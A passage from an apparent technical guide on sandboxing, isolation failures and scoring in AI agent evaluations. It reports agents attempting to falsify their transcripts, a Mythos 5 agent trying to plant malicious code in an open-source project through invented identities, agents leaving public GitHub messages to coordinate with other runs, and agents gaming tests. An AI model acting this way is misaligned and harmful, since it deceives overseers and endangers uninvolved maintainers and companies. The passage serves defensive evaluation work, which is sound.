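The evaluator should collect this evidence outside the sandbox. In the OpenAI incident, agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two reports may refer to different copies of the logs. A firewall's log would be useful in either case, because altering a transcript doesn't alter the firewall's record of the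 agent's connections.

### An open network by design

AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The evaluation compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. In the terms of AISI's sandboxing protocol, this setup had a strong host boundary and an open network.

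In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't sanctioned:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs, but warns that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, because people were careful and not because a technical barrier prevented it.

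In the table, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The difference may be real, but the runs weren't independent here either. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

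Giving each run its own proxy can't prevent this kind of communication, because it took place on a public website. Running the agents one after another wouldn't be enough either, since posts stay online after a run ends. If an evaluation needs both an open network and independent runs, the evaluator has to stop agents from publishing anything, or at least find and delete what they publish before the next run starts. Blocking uploads to the best-known sites would help, but OpenAI's case shows that an agent needs very little to leave a message.

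AISI detected the activity on 28 July, when a security tool flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. This was the fastest detection of the three cases, but it was partly luck, because the monitoring was general-purpose and might have missed an agent that posted on GitHub over an ordinary connection. Monitoring on an open network has to distinguish harmful connections from legitimate downloads, which usually requires checking what the agent is doing as well as where it connects.

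The agents' instructions were also incomplete. They listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In several runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents that had everything they needed behaved the same way.

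AISI had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its simulated networks. Internet access will need a specific justification each time. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run.

### Network rules that the agent can't change

Fine-grained rules are useful only if the agent can't rewrite them. Agents often have administrator rights inside their container so that they can install software. If the firewall runs in the same container with the same rights, an agent can switch it off, perhaps while trying to fix a failed download.

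*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, in a system built at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong to train coding agents. A *sidecar*, a helper container that runs next to the agent's container, controls the network restrictions. It has privileges that the agent's container lacks, so the agent can't modify the rules.

The rules also change with the phase of the run, which is useful because set-up may need to download packages while the agent may need no outside access. LEGO-RL also includes everything the grader needs in the task image, so grading doesn't depend on the network.

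The tasks in LEGO-RL come from public software projects, and its firewall is meant to stop agents from downloading the official fix instead of writing one. Du and colleagues put the incidence of this at 1.9% before they added the firewall. A larger share of agents, from 4.6% to 20.5%, found the answer in the project's own history. Blocking internet access would not have prevented that, so LEGO-RL also hides the history. Du and colleagues don't report the rates with the defences in place, and they caution that the defences cover only the kinds of cheating they had seen.

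In an ordinary Kubernetes pod, an agent that takes over the host could change the sidecar's rules. The firewall that stopped OpenAI's agent on 9 July still worked after the agent had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. For agents that might attempt an escape, a sidecar is better as an inner layer, with a second firewall outside that machine. OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster.

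Neither firewall would have prevented AISI's incident if its rules had allowed free access to GitHub, because protecting rules from the agent doesn't ensure that they are the right rules.

### Realism and the risk to third parties

Evaluators disagree about how much of the internet an agent should be able to reach. Irregular maintains that models need internet access for a full test of their cyber capabilities (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). AISI opened its network for the same reason. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and adapt them. An agent that can't do this may fail a task it would complete outside the laboratory.

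That kind of error can also hurt third parties. If a closed test makes a model look less capable than it is, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards, and people who misuse it will later cause harm. Anyone who closes the network to protect the public should weigh this risk.

But the people affected by an open test haven't agreed to take part in it. The companies that ran Mythos 5's package had no connection with Anthropic's evaluation, and the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had none with AISI's. They also bear the risk of a test whose results go to the evaluator. That risk grows as models become more capable, so a decision that was reasonable for last year's models may not be reasonable now. AISI admits that it didn't revisit its own decision quickly enough.

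An open network doesn't always make a test more realistic. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can build an attack, but an agent that finds the solution online or picks up another run's notes has only shown that it can search. CyberScoop reports that Irregular unintentionally provided internet access in the exercises behind the incidents. Those runs were designed as closed tests, so the access made their results harder to interpret.

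One possible compromise is to leave the network open and rely on instructions and ordinary safeguards to get the agent to use it responsibly. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if it had been told clearly which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

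This effect is large, but it doesn't reliably contain the agents. A hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack would still leave about seven, and one may be enough. Instructions that hold a model back also change what the test measures, so an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do has to remove them.

The disagreement narrows considerably once the evaluator specifies what the agent needs the internet for. AISI wanted agents to download tools, which doesn't require opening accounts, sending messages or proposing changes to other people's software. A local mirror of common tools, or a cache that fetches pages without letting the agent post anything, would preserve most of the realism. Both would need the protection that OpenAI's proxy should have had, but would still lack some of what a determined attacker might look for.

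An evaluator can also measure how a closed network affects scores by running the same tasks with and without internet access, allowing access only for tasks that are unlikely to lead an agent to outside targets. If the scores are about the same, the closed-network results understate the agents' abilities very little. If they differ, the evaluator can use the logs of failed requests to find which tools or documents the agents were missing and add them to the mirror.

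Open network access is harder to justify for most machine-learning tasks than for cybersecurity tasks. An agent that trains a model needs packages, datasets, pretrained weights and documentation, which the evaluator can usually supply beforehand. Research agents are the main exception because they have to search current literature, and no mirror can include every paper they might need. But they only need to read, so an evaluator can block them from publishing without making the task less realistic.

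## Telling isolation failures from other causes of a failed run

Blocking outbound traffic protects third parties, but it can also make correct work fail. Yan and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, each with a *reference patch*, a fix that should pass the tests. They graded all 500 reference patches under different sandbox settings, and the verdicts on 15 changed. Blocking the network changed 11 of them, and processor restrictions changed the other four.

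This experiment involved no agent, so the changes must have had another cause. If blocking the network made all 11 patches fail, an agent that wrote the correct fix for every task would score 97.8%, and the harness would record the other 11 tasks as ordinary failures.

A run can fail because the agent makes a mistake, reaches a resource limit, suffers interference or needs a connection that the sandbox blocks. The task or grader may also be faulty, or the harness or the model's API may break. Any of these can lead to a score of zero, so evaluators can't identify the cause from the score alone.

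### Checking the task before any agent runs

Yan and colleagues varied eight settings, each with two options: processor quota, number of cores, memory limit, outbound network, user account, shared memory, time zone and Python's hash seed. They tested 16 of the 256 possible combinations, chosen so that each option appeared in eight of them, with the other settings balanced between the two groups of eight. Comparing the two groups gives the effect of that setting.

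The smaller design can't identify which pair of settings caused a failure when neither setting causes it alone. If a patch fails only with little memory and one core together, the results narrow the cause to a group of possible pairs. The team therefore checked every changed verdict against the logs. They also graded each patch at least twice under every combination, which helps to separate the effect of a setting from unreliable tests. Two of the 500 tasks had unreliable tests, and two others failed consistently because of problems with their images.

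In a second set of 2,401 tasks, the verdicts on 115 (4.8%) depended on the settings. Twenty-two tasks in that set came from Modin, a Python library for processing large tables, and their reference patches ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. An agent working on one of these tasks with 8 GiB would probably have failed even with a correct fix.

A *preflight check* tests the environment and the grader before any agent runs. Sandman's check requires the reference patch to pass twice and an empty patch to fail twice, in fresh sandboxes with the job's own settings. If the reference patch fails, a correct solution can't earn credit under those settings. If the empty patch passes, an agent can earn credit without fixing anything.

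An empty patch passed the tests for two tasks from the web framework Django. An earlier training campaign had used both tasks without checking whether an empty patch would pass. Under stricter tests, 19% to 23% of the successes it recorded on them were wrong.

The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or at most 14 sandbox-hours for a benchmark of 100 such tasks. It would take longer for tasks whose reference solution trains a model for hours.

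A task can pass the check and still be unfair. The check grades a stored patch, so it doesn't test whether the harness correctly extracts an agent's changes from the workspace. A valid solution may also need more memory than the reference solution, as happened on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An evaluator can reduce the memory risk by checking a second valid solution that uses larger libraries.

Sandman also runs a probe inside each grading sandbox to compare the actual settings with the declared ones. Of 7,514 stored readings, 116 had a memory limit different from the declared one (one was 8 GiB and the other 16). Without such a probe, an evaluator could investigate a failure under settings that the failed run never had.

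### A procedure for a failed run

The evaluator can work through a failure in this order:

1. Keep the sandbox, its logs and the agent's final files until someone has classified the failure.
2. Find the stage at which the run stopped: sandbox creation, set-up, the agent's work or grading.
3. Grade the reference solution and an empty submission under the failed run's exact settings.
4. Grade the agent's saved submission again in a fresh sandbox.
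5. Choose the most likely cause from the evidence, then repeat the recorded commands with only the matching condition changed. Repeat them with nothing changed as a control.
6. If the result doesn't settle the question, test the next most likely cause. If no rerun separates the causes, record the cause as unknown.

| Suspected cause | Evidence | Rerun that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Wrong output or an early stop, with no infrastructure event in any log | Several new attempts under the same settings, and the reference solution |
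| Resource limit | Exit status 137, memory-kill events, or a processor quota used up in most periods | The same commands with only that limit raised |
| Interference | Scheduler records of other runs on the machine, GPU activity beyond the run's own, or a sudden drop in training speed | The same commands alone, then beside a similar neighbour |
| Blocked network | Failed name lookups, or refused connections in the firewall log | The same commands with only the needed destination opened |
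| Faulty task or grader | Different agents failing the same test | The reference solution and an empty submission |
| Harness or model-API fault | Provider errors, retries, lost connections or cut-off output | The same commands entered directly in the sandbox, or a fixed script in place of the model |

Exit status 137 means a process received a kill signal. The kernel sends this signal when a container runs out of memory, but a harness may also send it when a command exceeds its time limit. The control group's count of memory kills distinguishes the two cases.

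The kernel log shows whether the container reached its own limit or the whole machine ran out of memory. If the machine ran out while the container was below its limit, the evaluator had allotted more memory than the machine could supply.

A run can also exit with status zero after the kernel has killed one of its processes for lack of memory, so the evaluator should save the number of out-of-memory kills for every run.

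When containers share a GPU through time-slicing, GPU telemetry doesn't show which container caused the activity, so the evaluator also needs the scheduler's record of which runs were assigned the GPU and when. Interference can distort GPU timings without causing an error, so a log with no errors doesn't rule it out.

### Why the rerun should repeat recorded commands

Rerunning the agent is a poor way to test for an infrastructure fault, because the agent may act differently the second time. If it solves a task 45% of the time, nearly half of its failed runs will succeed when repeated with nothing changed. If the evaluator had raised the memory limit before the rerun, a success would look like evidence that the first run failed for lack of memory.

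At a 45% success rate, three successes in a row would happen by chance 9% of the time (0.45³), and five in a row about 2% of the time. Repeating the recorded commands removes most of this variation, but it can't show what the agent would have done with more memory from the start. Testing that requires several new attempts at each memory limit.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a useful rerun. On five Terminal-Bench tasks, the tests ran out of time under two agent programs and at every reasoning setting. The researchers regraded one program's solutions with a one-hour limit, and all five timed out again.

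The same tasks failed under both programs, so an error by one agent is unlikely to be the cause. They also failed with the longer limit, so the tests probably didn't just need a little more time. The cause could still be a faulty task, a faulty grader or a missing connection, and the next step would be to run the reference solution.

The stage at which a run stops can also point to the cause. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs with LEGO-RL, only 60 of 172 attempts reached grading, and the team traced the problem to task set-up. The validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150, which looked like a sharp decline in the model. If the 0.150 covers all 172 attempts, about 26 succeeded, or 43% of those graded. That is still below the earlier 55.6%, so set-up failures may not explain the whole decline, although the graded attempts may have been on harder tasks.

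### Harness faults that look like agent errors

Two other cases from LEGO-RL had almost the same symptom but different causes. In one, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software that reads the model's tool calls was incompatible with the model. In the other, the average fell from 19 turns to about one because the model had started during training to write its commands as ordinary text instead of valid tool calls, and the harness didn't execute them. Set-up failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts around the time of the decline, so they couldn't explain it.

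An evaluator could separate these causes by running an earlier version of the same model through the same harness. If the earlier version also stops after one turn, the harness is probably the cause.

Sandman's records contain harness faults that would be hard to detect from a transcript:

- An early file editor read at most 2,000 lines of a file. In a test on longer files, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines in total because the editor wrote back only the part it had read. A reviewer might have concluded that the agent had deleted the code.
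- If an agent sent a shell command with an unfinished block of text, an early version waited 300 seconds and returned the status for a timeout. The agent had made a syntax error, but the harness reported a slow command. Sandman now rejects such commands in about 4 milliseconds.
- If the message containing a command's exit status arrived in pieces, an early version could report a failed command as successful. In a test built to reproduce the bug, it did so for all 200 failing commands.

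The exit-status bug was present in all four production campaigns, and Yan and colleagues can't tell from the records how often it occurred. An agent that received a false success might have moved on from a broken installation, and its later failure would have looked like carelessness. Sandman now accepts an exit status only from a complete message and restarts the shell if it can't get one.

An evaluator can test for such faults by running a fixed script through the harness before the evaluation. The script should include a command that fails, one that produces very long output, one that exceeds its time limit, and an edit to a large file. The evaluator knows the expected result of each step, so any difference must come from the harness or the sandbox.

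### Isolation failures that produce a success

Evaluators usually investigate failed runs, so an isolation failure that raises the score can go unnoticed. For *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents manage memory across sessions, an audit invalidated the first run because the agents had not been isolated. One baseline scored about 0.73 before the fix and 0.59 in a later version with isolated files. The drop is consistent with leakage, but both scores come from unstable early versions of the benchmark that have since been replaced, so the drop doesn't measure how much leakage raised the score.

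*DreamBench-SWE* now keeps the hidden tests and reference solutions out of the agent's container. If it can't set up the isolated container, it records an isolation failure instead of running the agent without one. Some runs are lost this way, but it prevents an unnoticed change in what the agent can read.

An agent may also get help from what earlier runs left behind. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of system prompts for scientific work, ran its agents on a cloud service that sometimes reused containers. The service cleared the working directory between runs but kept installed packages and two other directories. A later agent could therefore have saved time by using packages or cached files left by an earlier one. Nobody had logged the container identifiers, so the researchers couldn't determine which runs had shared a container.

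Graders can produce false successes on their own. Du and colleagues found that the grader applied the reference patch in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected. Any submission to such a task could pass, even an empty one, so a preflight check should catch the fault.

A preflight check won't catch an agent that changes how the tests run. One agent on Sandman added a configuration file that made the tests pass without a fix. A later search of 72,496 distinct patches found ten rewarded submissions with such files, but none of the files had changed the verdict. The search covered only part of two of the four campaigns. Sandman now leaves test-configuration files out of the patches it grades.

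Interference can also make a failed run look successful. Suppose a GPU routine takes 10 milliseconds on an idle card but 13 when another job is running on it. If the harness times the original routine during the other job and the agent's submission after that job has finished, it will record a 23% reduction in running time even if the agent submitted the routine unchanged.

To find such cases, an evaluator can examine a random sample of successful runs in the same way as failures. Regrading the saved submission in a fresh sandbox tests for leftovers in the grader, and timing the original and new routines again on an idle card tests for interference. If the evaluator suspects leakage, the agent needs several new attempts with the source of the leak removed, because an agent that solved the task honestly may also fail a second attempt. File-access and firewall logs can provide more direct evidence,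 as they could for the agents that reached the internet in 2026.

### Cases that nobody could explain

Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems, and for ten of them they estimate an upper bound on the GPU time lost. The cause of four of the ten is "not established". These four account for up to 3,721 GPU-hours, about half the total for all ten. In the largest of the four, ten training runs stopped making progress during heavy activity on the shared cluster.

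Missing evidence made some causes harder to establish. One faulty grading sandbox gave four correct submissions a score of zero, but Sandman deleted the sandbox before anyone could inspect it. In another campaign, the warnings for nearly 40,000 failed sandbox requests contained only the first line of each error. The team attributed the failures to unreachable admission webhooks after reading the full error messages for a sample, so this diagnosis is probably right for most failures but isn't confirmed for each.

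An "unknown" category is better than guessing why a run failed. If an evaluator calls every unexplained failure an infrastructure error, the agent's score will usually rise. Blaming the agent every time will make it look weak when the cluster is faulty. *Accelerate Bench* reports four runs with an indeterminate error as a separate category.

### Rules for failures and the dispute over timeouts

Benchmarks handle these failures differently:

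| Source | Run lost to infrastructure | Run that reaches its time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, LEGO-RL training | Excluded | Excluded |
| *Accelerate Bench* | Replaced by a new or continued run | Scored as the agent's failure |
| Buchanan and colleagues, analysis of Terminal-Bench failures | Excluded | Graded on the files the agent left |
| *Scientific Agents* | Recorded as a provider error | Scored zero |
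| *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* | Kept in the total | Kept in the total |

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the BrainBench benchmark to test how well agents analyse recordings of brain activity. They repeat a run only if they have independently verified an infrastructure failure, such as a lost API connection or a container that didn't start. Invalid code, incorrect tool use and incomplete reports count against the agent.

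In AutoResearchEval, a success can also be invalid, like the formula that an agent copied from its instructions.

The main disagreement is about runs that exhaust their time or memory. *Accelerate Bench* counts both as the agent's failure, and ResearchGym lists poor management of time and resources among the ways agents fail. This is reasonable when the agent knows its time and memory limits and gets all the resources it was promised, since a human researcher with four hours on a GPU also has to choose an experiment that fits.

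LEGO-RL excludes attempts that time out but keeps those that reach a limit on turns or tokens. This makes sense because a slow API or a busy machine can use up an agent's time without adding any turns. In training, LEGO-RL excluded 7.1% of attempts with the Claude Code harness, mostly because of timeouts, and 2.4% with another harness on the same sandbox system.

Excluding every timeout from an evaluation's score would reward an agent for getting stuck. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, submits a wrong answer in 30 and times out in 20. Its score is 50% if timeouts count as failures and 62.5% if they are excluded. If the 30 runs with wrong answers had also timed out, the score excluding timeouts would be 100%.

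The choice can greatly affect an agent's score. In *KISS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents set up and run a simulation of river flow. A trial succeeded only if the agent completed every step and the simulation met a minimum standard of accuracy. Timeouts accounted for 88% of the failures of a Claude Sonnet model. If this model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded in 84% of its 300 trials, excluding the timeouts would raise its score to about 98%.

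The same study attributes 43% of one Kimi model's failures to lost connections and 43% of one Codex model's failures to errors caused by its sandbox. BrainBench's rule would allow a rerun after a verified loss of connection, but the success rates in *KISS* appear to count these trials as failures. Comparing the agents in *KISS* therefore also means comparing the reliability of the services they ran on.

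A run that times out may still have completed its task. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out Terminal-Bench runs they graded had passed. Automatically scoring timeouts as zero would have counted those runs as failures.

An evaluator can explain many timeouts by separating the time the agent spent working from delays it couldn't control. Suppose a run with a four-hour limit lost 40 minutes to API retries, and its last training job needed another 20 minutes. The run would probably have finished without the retries, so the evaluator should not count the timeout as the agent's failure. If the job needed two more hours, the agent would have run out of time anyway.

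Memory failures can be treated the same way. The agent is responsible if its processes exceeded a limit that it knew about and that the evaluator enforced as stated. The evaluator is responsible if the machine ran out of memory while the container was within its limit. If the limit was too low for any valid solution, the task is at fault.

### How to score lost runs

Suppose an evaluation plans 200 runs, of which 90 succeed, 98 fail and 12 are lost to infrastructure errors. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the lost runs:

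| Treatment of the 12 lost runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 90 / 200 | 45.0% |
| Exclude | 90 / 188 | 47.9% |
| Count as successes | 102 / 200 | 51.0% |

The first and last rows give the lowest and highest scores that the 200 runs could have produced if none had been lost. These bounds don't include sampling error, which would widen the range.

Excluding lost runs gives the right answer only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. If their chance of success was q, the expected score without any losses is

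(90 + 12q) / 200.

With q at 20%, this is 46.2%, so excluding the lost runs would overstate the score by 1.7 points.

Lost runs may well have been more likely to fail, because hard tasks tend to take longer and long runs are more exposed to faults. If a run has a 1% chance of being lost in each hour, an eight-hour run has an almost 8% chance of being lost. Excluding lost runs then removes more attempts at hard tasks than at easy ones. The bias can also go the other way, for example if the best approach to a task uses so much memory that it often crashes a poorly configured machine.

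Counting every lost run as a failure can also mislead, especially when some agents lose more runs than others. Du and colleagues evaluated the same model four times, before four different training experiments began. The four results differed by up to 2.4 percentage points with lost runs scored as zero, but by at most 0.8 points with lost runs excluded. Because the model was the same each time, excluding lost runs made this comparison fairer. But all four scores could still be too high if the lost tasks were harder than average.

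When many runs are lost, neither treatment gives a precise score. Because of infrastructure errors, Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of the Terminal-Bench runs they had collected. If an agent lost that share of its runs and succeeded in 60% of the rest, its score could have been anywhere from 44% to 71% had no runs been lost.

Replacing each lost run with another attempt at the same task at least keeps the mix of tasks unchanged. *Accelerate Bench* did this to get exactly three scored runs of each task for eight agents. It lists 768 scored runs for these agents and another 345 that it didn't score, 215 of them after repeated API failures.

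Replacing lost runs still leaves some bias if long attempts at a task are lost more often than short ones, because the scored runs then include too many short attempts. *Accelerate Bench* partly avoids this by letting some runs continue from their earlier history, but each continuation gets a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 91 continued runs, ten took more than eight hours in total, longer than an uninterrupted agent would have had.

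Retries can also distort reliability figures. In one of Sandman's campaigns, only 69.5% of the recorded attempts to start an agent obtained a sandbox, because every retry during an outage counted as a new attempt. The outages didn't affect 27 of the 39 training runs, and in those runs the figure was 99.7%. An evaluator should therefore report the numbers of planned runs, attempts, replacements and lost runs separately.

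Reporting the score under more than one way of counting the affected runs shows whether the choice changes the result. *Scientific Agents* did this for runs affected by its watchdog timer, which stopped agents that took too long. The difference between the two conditions it compared was 10.0 percentage points both in the main analysis and when those runs were scored as zero.

### How mistaken reruns raise a score

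A diagnostic rerun should not automatically replace the original result. If the evaluator mistakes a genuine failure for an infrastructure error and scores the rerun, the agent gets a second attempt. Evaluators rarely rerun successes, so these mistakes nearly always raise the score.

Suppose an agent has a 45% chance of success on every task, and the evaluator mistakenly reruns 10% of its genuine failures. On average, 55% of runs fail, so the evaluator reruns 5.5% of all runs. Of these, 45% succeed the second time, which adds about 2.5 percentage points:

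0.45 + 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.475.

The expected score rises from 45% to about 47.5%, although the agent is no better. More runs don't correct this, because the error is systematic.

The increase is smaller when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent always fails half of the tasks and solves the other half 90% of the time, its average is still 45%. Rerunning the tasks it always fails never helps, so mistaken reruns raise the expected score by only about 0.5 points. The 2.5-point increase is therefore the most that a 10% error rate can cause at this average, as long as each failure gets at most one rerun.

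To prevent this bias, the person or program that decides on reruns shouldn't see the score. The decision should rest on evidence such as a provider's error code or a container that never started, as in BrainBench. The same rule should apply to successful runs. If the evaluator reruns and rescores 10% of all runs, chosen without regard to their results, the expected score stays at 45%.
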